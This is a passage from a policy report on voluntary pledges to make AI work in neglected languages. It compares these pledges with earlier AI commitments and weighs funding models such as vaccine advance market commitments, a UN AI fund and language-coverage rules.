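It is also unclear when someone becomes "able to use" AI. A chatbot will attempt an answer in almost any written language, and Meta's freely available speech models cover more than 1,600 languages. On a loose reading, companies have therefore already reached many of the 3.4 billion. The pledge also contains a stricter standard, that AI should work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them", but includes no method for measuring it.

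In Intron's test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 8% of words wrong in Swahili, 25% in Amharic and 27% in Hausa. If the signatories counted a language as served whenever a model got fewer than 30% of words wrong, all three would already qualify. With a limit of 20%, Amharic and Hausa would not, and the signatories would have 130 to 154 million more people to reach.

Better language data cannot achieve the goal alone, and the signatories acknowledge that people also need electricity, an internet connection and cheap devices. About 66% of people in the Global South use the internet. If the same share of the 3.4 billion did, nearly 1.2 billion would be offline. The real number is probably higher because speakers of neglected languages tend to be poorer.

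Counting people also favours large languages. It would take 68,000 languages with 50,000 speakers each to reach 3.4 billion people, and that is almost ten times as many languages as exist. Counting people makes sense if the aim is to help as many as possible, but the coalition could meet its goal and still leave out most of the world's languages.

### Who signed, and who did not

The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 organisations and one individual, the Catholic archbishop Vincenzo Paglia. The large technology companies among them are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the AI developers include Anthropic, Mistral and Sarvam. Many of the others, such as Masakhane, AI4Bharat, Sunbird and Lelapa AI, already work on neglected languages. Governments are less well represented, though Senegal's telecommunications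 ministry, Britain's foreign ministry, Ethiopia's AI institute and India's Bhashini signed.

OpenAI is represented only by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The foundation could meet its obligations by making grants, so its signature is weaker evidence about ChatGPT than Google's is about Gemini.

Apple, Samsung, Meta, Cohere and Elon Musk's xAI are missing from the coalition, as are the Chinese developers. Meta and Cohere had signed in New Delhi. Apple and Samsung decide which languages hundreds of millions of phones support. Meta makes some of the best free speech-recognition tools for African languages, and DeepSeek's chatbot is unusually popular in Africa. These companies can still use any data the coalition publishes under an open licence, so their absence need not keep new languages out of their products. But they have not promised to help pay for the data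 or to publish results.

### Six questions for both pledges

| Question | New Delhi commitments | Joint language commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A number for each signatory? | No | None published |
| A date? | 2027 for usage data; none reported for language tests | September 2031 for the shared goal |
| A public measure of success? | No; companies choose their tests | Promised, but not yet chosen |
| Money? | No sum | No shared sum |
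| An independent check? | None announced | Not settled |
| A consequence for failure? | No | No |

The second pledge may become stronger. The Gates Foundation expects the signatories to work out its structure and governance by about September 2027, and a secretariat will track what each signatory has committed to do, according to Pollard. If the secretariat publishes those commitments, two of the answers in the table could improve. A single target would make little sense for signatories as different as Unicef, Nvidia and an archbishop, but each AI developer could name the languages it will support and say how well it will support them.

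Neither pledge contains anything as specific as a promise that, by the end of 2027, a company's assistant would get no more than 15% of words wrong in Hausa phone calls, in a test run by a Nigerian university. The signatories of the second pledge say they will report progress "as we achieve milestones", so they could report successes and leave out the milestones they miss.

The joint text names no amount, but money is available. A week before the launch, the Gates Foundation promised $1 billion for AI work in health, education and farming, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality; pledges $1B to expand access* (2026). Recording speech in all of Africa's languages would cost nearly $100 million by the earlier estimate, about a tenth of that pledge. But the pledge has many other uses, and the foundation has not said how much will go to language.

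An earlier pledge did give an amount. Devex reported that donors including the Gates Foundation and the German, British and Canadian governments had committed $10 million to bring African languages into AI models. At African Next Voices' cost per hour, that would pay for roughly 42,000 hours of speech, so outsiders can at least estimate what the donors should be able to deliver.

### Why a voluntary pledge might help

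Companies can sign a pledge much faster than governments can agree on a treaty or pass laws in dozens of countries. Binding international rules also seem unlikely for now. The American delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI, according to The Asia Group. In TIME, Isabella Wilkinson of the policy institute Chatham House calls a full global consensus on how to govern AI "a far cry from reality".

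Many improvements do not require new rules or technology. Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, told Pollard that the work would be worth doing even if AI stopped advancing today. This is persuasive, since better recordings and tests would make existing models more useful.

A coalition might also solve the free-riding problem described earlier. If the three companies in that example split the $10 million cost of the Hausa data equally, each would pay about $3.3 million and gain about $0.7 million. But the joint commitment does not set any company's share of the cost, so a company can sign it and still wait for the Gates Foundation or a competitor to buy the data.

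Signatories are already sharing some costs. Microsoft, Google's charitable arm, the Gates Foundation and Masakhane fund open data and tools for African languages through a joint programme, described in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*.

A public promise can affect a company's reputation. Journalists can ask Google in 2028 which languages it has tested, and employees who want to fund work on Amharic can point to what their chief executive signed. This works best when outsiders can check whether the company has kept its promise, and the main weakness of both pledges is that this is hard to check.

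### Tests that a company picks for itself

A company that chooses its own tests can choose ones its model does well on. It might test Swahili and leave out Wolof, or use a translated school exam when most of its users ask about medicine. A standard multilingual exam that OpenAI published includes Swahili and Yoruba but not Hausa or Amharic, so a good average score on it is weak evidence of how well a model works in Hausa. Microsoft's review suggests that in many languages even an honest company would struggle to find several good tests.

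Translated tests can also leave out what users need to know. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India but much rarer in most Western countries. A health test translated from English might barely mention it. They prefer tests that local people help to write, such as Samiksha. For that test, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Indian community health workers what words patients use and how long an answer should be.

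The Gates Foundation gives an example of an error that a general test could miss. When a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her waters have broken, a model might translate her words as "thrown away water", according to Pollard. The translation could still score very well if every other sentence were right, but a nurse who relied on it would miss the start of labour.

Companies could also satisfy both pledges largely with work they had already planned. Before it signed the September pledge, Google was already paying for Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. That target is more than eight times what African Next Voices had collected by 2026. The recordings are valuable, but if the coalition counts them as progress, nobody will be able to tell what the pledge added.

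The signatories of the joint text say they should set benchmarks and "ensure model-makers use them", which could address the problem of companies choosing their own tests. They have not explained how the coalition would make Google or Anthropic use a benchmark on which their models did badly. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators to be independent of the companies, and want the companies to publish their own results regularly. They point out that companies running access programmes for researchers usually get to choose the researchers.

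### What happened to the White House promises

An earlier set of AI promises offers some evidence on whether companies keep such promises. In 2023 fifteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments negotiated by the US government, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect them from theft and tell the public about the models' limitations. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

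In 2025 researchers scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average company received just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The weakest area was protecting model parameters from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the scores may understate how many promises companies kept. They may also overstate the promises' effect, because companies had commercial reasons to do some of this work anyway, and nobody knows how much they would have done without the White House's involvement.

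The wide range of scores still makes it unlikely that all the 2026 signatories will do equally well. The best may publish detailed results for dozens of languages while others publish almost nothing, and neither pledge penalizes companies that lag. The safety commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024 at least included a promise to explain how outsiders are involved in checking them. But the wording in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is "how, if at all", so a company could keep that promise by saying that no outsiders are involved.

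Promises about language are easier to check than promises about security, because anyone with an account can ask Gemini a question in Hausa. Outsiders cannot inspect how Google protects the model's parameters. If each test cost about as much as running AfroBench on GPT-4o, a university could test one model from each of the seven foreign companies named as New Delhi signatories for less than $20,000. Speech tests would cost more, because somebody has to record and transcribe calls that are not in the models' training data. The coalition could pay for both kinds of test and publish the results every year, including those for companies that did not sign.

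## Proposals to pay for or require wider language coverage

A company that signs a voluntary pledge can still ignore a language without losing anything. Donors and governments could change that by paying for results or by making local-language support a condition of doing business. The Center for Global Development has one of the more developed payment proposals, a centrally funded market in local language data, with a vaccine programme as its precedent.

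### How donors created a market for a vaccine

In the mid-2000s pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and companies were testing vaccines for the strains found in poor ones. But they had little reason to build factories for customers who couldn't pay much. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) describes a further obstacle, which economists call hold-up. Once a company has built its factory, buyers can push the price down until it barely covers the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none.

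In an advance market commitment, funders deal with hold-up by making a binding promise, before a product exists, to pay for it if it meets set standards. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines. Italy promised $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each.

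According to *How it works*, by Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, a company had to offer doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the target of 200 million doses a year. A company offering 50 million doses a year would get a quarter of the fund, or $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses.

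| | Doses over ten years | Company receives per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early doses, with the extra payment | 107 million | $7.00 | $750 million |
| Later doses | 393 million | $3.50 | $1,375 million |
| Total | 500 million | $4.25 on average | $2,125 million |

Gavi and the countries using the vaccine paid the basic $3.50. The World Health Organization set the technical standard, an independent committee decided which vaccines met it, and Unicef signed the supply contracts.

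The donors tied each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promised because, with a simple subsidy per dose, a company with no competitors could run a small factory for many years and still collect all the money.

### What the vaccine fund achieved

Gavi reports that by the end of 2019 it had helped 60 countries vaccinate more than 215 million children. Coverage in the countries it supports had reached 49%, just above the world average of 48%.

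Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) estimate in *Advance Market Commitments* that the pneumococcal vaccine saved 700,000 lives. They do not attribute this to the advance commitment, because nobody knows what companies would have done without it. For a rough comparison, they looked at the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Poor countries caught up with worldwide coverage almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison is useful but rests on a single other vaccine, and all three economists had helped to design the commitment.

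Gavi's final evaluation, which compared the programme with three other vaccines, was also mixed. Gavi found that the commitment increased supply and probably coverage, but found no evidence that it sped up the development of new vaccines. Gavi also reported serious shortages in the first three or four years and little price competition.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) is more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) reports that 82% of the money went to two large companies, Pfizer and GSK. The Serum Institute of India, the first developing-country manufacturer to qualify, got 5%, and only in 2020. The fund had no plan to help such manufacturers acquire the technology. Shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries, and MSF cites an estimate that 26 million children were born without access to it as a result.

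MSF also argues that donors paid too much because they knew too little about the companies' costs. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price, but they reply that offering too little is the worse mistake, since children die if companies refuse. By one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried at least a 4% risk of refusal, though that figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

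### From doses to data

A proposal published by the Center for Global Development calls for a central fund to reward people who supply useful data in their own language, which any developer could then use. Community members would check each contribution. Payment would depend on how much the data helped people use real services, such as medical or farming advice, rather than on the number of hours or words. Developers who used the data would send back what they learned from users' requests. The proposal is presented as an incomplete design and as its writers' own view, not the Center's.

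The vaccine fund's donors paid Pfizer for finished doses and left it to buy its own ingredients, whereas the data market would pay for an ingredient, the data. A design closer to the vaccine fund would pay for a working service. The table shows how the roles in the vaccine fund might carry over.

| Job | Vaccine fund | Possible language fund |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | World Health Organization | Health ministry and speakers of the language |
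| Test the product | Independent committee | Local university, with recordings that developers have never seen |
| Trigger payment | Delivery of an approved dose | A completed call, with spot checks on the answers |
| Limit the price | $3.50 a dose for ten years | 5 cents a call for five years |

Suppose donors want a telephone line that answers health questions in a language with 10 million speakers. They promise a developer 30 cents for each of the first 20 million calls, or up to $6 million, if its service gets no more than 15% of words wrong on ordinary phone calls and gives safe answers to at least 95% of test questions. The health ministry also pays 5 cents for every call. Each call costs the developer 4 cents to run, and data, testing and support cost $5 million. These sums are invented and cover five years.

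| | No donors, 100 million calls | Donors, 100 million calls | Donors, 10 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry pays | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Donors pay | – | $6.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Running costs | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | $0.4 million |
| Data, testing and support | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Result for the developer | $4.0 million loss | $2.0 million profit | $1.9 million loss |

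The donors pay nothing if nobody builds a good enough service. The developer takes the risk that few people will call, and Google can survive a $1.9 million loss much more easily than a start-up in Kampala. A language fund could therefore end up like the vaccine fund, with most of the money going to companies that were already large.

Paying part of the money in advance as grants would help smaller developers. Kremer and colleagues say such grants should accompany an advance commitment, and the Serum Institute received substantial ones. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* recommends relying on grants, with nonprofits fine-tuning existing models for languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Swahili, and collecting raw data for those with less. A Gates Foundation official estimated in Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* that work on about 40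 African languages would cost $50 million over four years, or $1.25 million each. At that price, the $6 million in the example would pay for work on nearly five languages, but the donors would have to pay even if none of it produced a usable service.

### What is a recording worth?

The Center for Global Development paper acknowledges that it is hard to trace how one person's data affects a finished service. In principle, a developer could retrain the model without that person's recordings and measure how much worse it became, but with 1,000 contributors this would take 1,001 training runs. It could also give absurd results. If two people had recorded much the same sentences, removing either one's recordings would make no difference, so neither would be paid. Paying for a finished service avoids the problem, because the developer decides what to pay for data. But the developer may then keep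 the data private, and a contract that required publication would bring back the free-rider problem.

Reviewers might also collude by approving each other's bad recordings. To prevent this, the proposal would have several people review each contribution, choose them from similar communities in different places, and monitor their work. This works best for languages with many speakers. If a tenth of a very large pool of reviewers are dishonest and three chosen at random check each recording, all three will be dishonest for about one recording in 1,000. In a language with only 20 reviewers, eight of them dishonest, all three would be dishonest for about one recording in 20.

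Privacy is a third difficulty, since a recording can identify the speaker and the most useful conversations may be about illness. Software can remove names from text or disguise a voice while keeping the words, but disguising a voice may also remove some of the accent that a speech recogniser needs to learn.

A fund that pays for use also needs a measure of whether the service helped. Daniel Björkegren, in another article for the Center for Global Development, suggests that AI companies publish how many requests they receive in each language and how often users give up. He thinks these figures could be better evidence than benchmarks because they reflect whether a model meets people's needs. Basing payment on them would be risky, though, because the company would be reporting on itself, and a user who gets a fluent but wrong answer, as in the Mongolian test described earlier, has no reason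 to give up.

AI also changes much faster than vaccines. Models such as Google's Gemma have improved so quickly in African languages that a standard could look demanding when donors set it and be easy a year later. Donors would then pay for progress that was coming anyway. MSF makes a similar complaint about the vaccine fund, which chose a disease that already had a vaccine. Kremer and colleagues warn that industry may lobby over a product's specifications. An AI company, for example, might push for the standard to be a translated school exam that its model already passes.

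The best design also depends on how close a product is to ready. For Hausa, where models already work moderately well, a fund could pay for calls. For a language with almost no recordings, developers would first need money for research and data. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, with a mix of quick successes and distant goals. A language fund could do the same, with Hausa among the quick successes.

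### What the United Nations has decided

Governments have discussed a global AI fund at the UN since 2024 but do not appear to have put money into one. In the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that the General Assembly adopted that year, they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options". The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, marks a milestone as complete because Guterres submitted a report on those options.

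The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a fund that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would go first to countries with almost no AI capacity, to give them basic skills, computing power, data and models within two to four years. The report lists data sets in low-resource languages among the needs but does not reserve a share of the fund for them.

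The report suggests several ways to raise the money, all voluntary. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the top rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion in transactions. Guterres compares the donations to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Passengers have to pay that charge where governments impose it, but a technology company could stop donating at any time. Other options include bonds that donors repay over many years, and cancelling a country's debt if it spends the money on AI instead.

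In February 2026 UN chief António Guterres set a $3 billion target for a Global AI Fund, according to UN News (2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated training centres for a UN-supported network. At a summit in Barbados in November, participants called for more investment and proposed that poorer countries share regional pools of processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

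The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, could not have created such a fund because its purpose is to exchange good practice and encourage common approaches, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and one of the four themes included AI's effects on language. The co-chairs' main conclusions, as presented in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call sustained investment "essential" but give no sum and name no donors. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had called for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The next session is in New York in May 2027.

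In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the United States' opposition to binding rules, telling the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A voluntary fund does not need American consent, though raising the money would be easier if the United States contributed.

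By the earlier estimate, recording speech in all of Africa's languages would take only about a thirtieth of the fund if it did reach $3 billion. The greater risk is that too much of the money will go to computing, as critics say has happened in India.

### African money and development banks

In 2025, delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa agreed to set up a $60 billion fund, the largest sum announced for AI in Africa. The UN report mentions the fund but cautions that several recent announcements had no clear source of money. The $10 million that donors pledged for African languages is one six-thousandth the size of the fund, but it has named donors and a definite purpose. The African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, guides member governments but does not oblige them to spend anything on a particular language.

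Development banks could be a steadier source of funding. Under a proposal in International Policy Digest, they would set aside money for language data and require translation and speech technology from the first day of any digital project they finance. A loan for a national identity system, for example, would include the cost of making it work in local languages. The World Bank's project on Chichewa with the Gates Foundation shows that such banks can fund this work. But they lend to governments, so a language is unlikely to benefit unless the government of a country where it is spoken asks for its inclusion.

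### Rules that require a local language

Some governments already require technology to work in particular languages. India's IS 16333 standard, introduced in 2016, requires phones sold in the country to display text in all 22 official languages and let users type in English, Hindi and at least one other. Phone makers stayed in India, presumably because the market was too large to give up and fonts and keyboards are cheap. Making a voice assistant understand 22 languages would cost far more.

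Quebec's Charter of the French Language requires software sold in the province to be available in French, unless no French version exists. A law with the same exception may do little for a neglected language. If Nigeria adopted one for Hausa, for example, a company could comply without ever making a Hausa version.

The European Union's AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to take account of the place and setting where people will use the systems. This could oblige a developer to consider local languages, but the Act does not list any that a product must support.

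Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, proposes that governments require developers to document which languages their products cover, and that safety tests before release check for weaknesses in individual languages. Governments could also make investment in local languages a condition of public contracts. National archives and broadcasters could refuse to share their material unless a developer promised to improve its model in the local language.

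A company will obey such a rule if the profit it expects from staying in the market exceeds the cost of complying. A company that earns $1 million a year in a small country would do better to leave than to spend $3 million a year supporting the national language. Schlaepfer suggests that countries form alliances to strengthen their position, and this works well when they share a language. Four countries that each bring in $1 million could together demand Swahili, because the company would lose $4 million by leaving and spend $3 million by complying. If each of the four demanded a different language, complying would cost $12 million, and the alliance would have no more power than its members had alone.

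Companies sometimes withhold products even from rich markets, as Apple did when it decided to keep its new Siri off iPhones in the European Union. If a small African country required AI tools to support Wolof or Chichewa, it might lose the English or French version that some of its people already use.

Requiring language coverage in public contracts is safer than requiring it by law, because a company that refuses the terms loses only the contract and the public can still use its products. A ministry can check for itself whether a company meets some of the terms. Câmara, whose company builds language models, lists eight tests that a buyer can run without seeing inside the model. One measures the local language's token premium. In another, the buyer asks the same question in ten new conversations and counts the different answers. None of the eight measures whether a model understands speech,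 so a ministry buying a telephone service would need its own test with local callers.

Contract terms are a weak tool for small governments because they do not spend much. In the telephone example, the ministry's $5 million left the developer with only $1 million after running costs, less than the $5 million it had spent on data, testing and support. A contract that required the language would probably have attracted no bidders. The donors' $6 million would have made the same contract profitable, so the two measures could work better together.

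### Who pays, who decides and who is left out

| | Advance commitment or data market | International public fund | Laws and contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, once a service or data set passes its tests | Governments and donors, often in advance | The company and its customers, or the government as buyer |
| Who decides what is good enough | Local reviewers or an independent committee | Expert panels and a committee of donors and recipients | A regulator, a court or the buyer |
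| Who is most likely to miss out | Languages with few users or few reviewers | Languages that no government puts forward | Unofficial languages and those of small markets |

Governments have a large say in the second and third columns, which is a problem for people whose government neglects or persecutes them. Rohingya speakers, for example, could not expect Myanmar to apply for money for them. The vaccine fund had a similar problem. According to testimony to Canada's parliament on openparliament.ca, humanitarian organisations had no clear way to get the vaccine for people the usual health systems did not reach. A language fund could avoid this by accepting applications from community groups and aid agencies as well as ministries.

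Very small languages need a different kind of payment. If a language had 50,000 speakers and they called at the same rate as in the example, they would make about 500,000 calls in five years. At 30 cents a call, the donors would pay the developer $150,000, far less than the $5 million cost. A grant for 200 hours of recordings would cost about $48,000 at African Next Voices' rate. It would not guarantee a working health line, but any developer who later found a cheaper way to build one could use the recordings.
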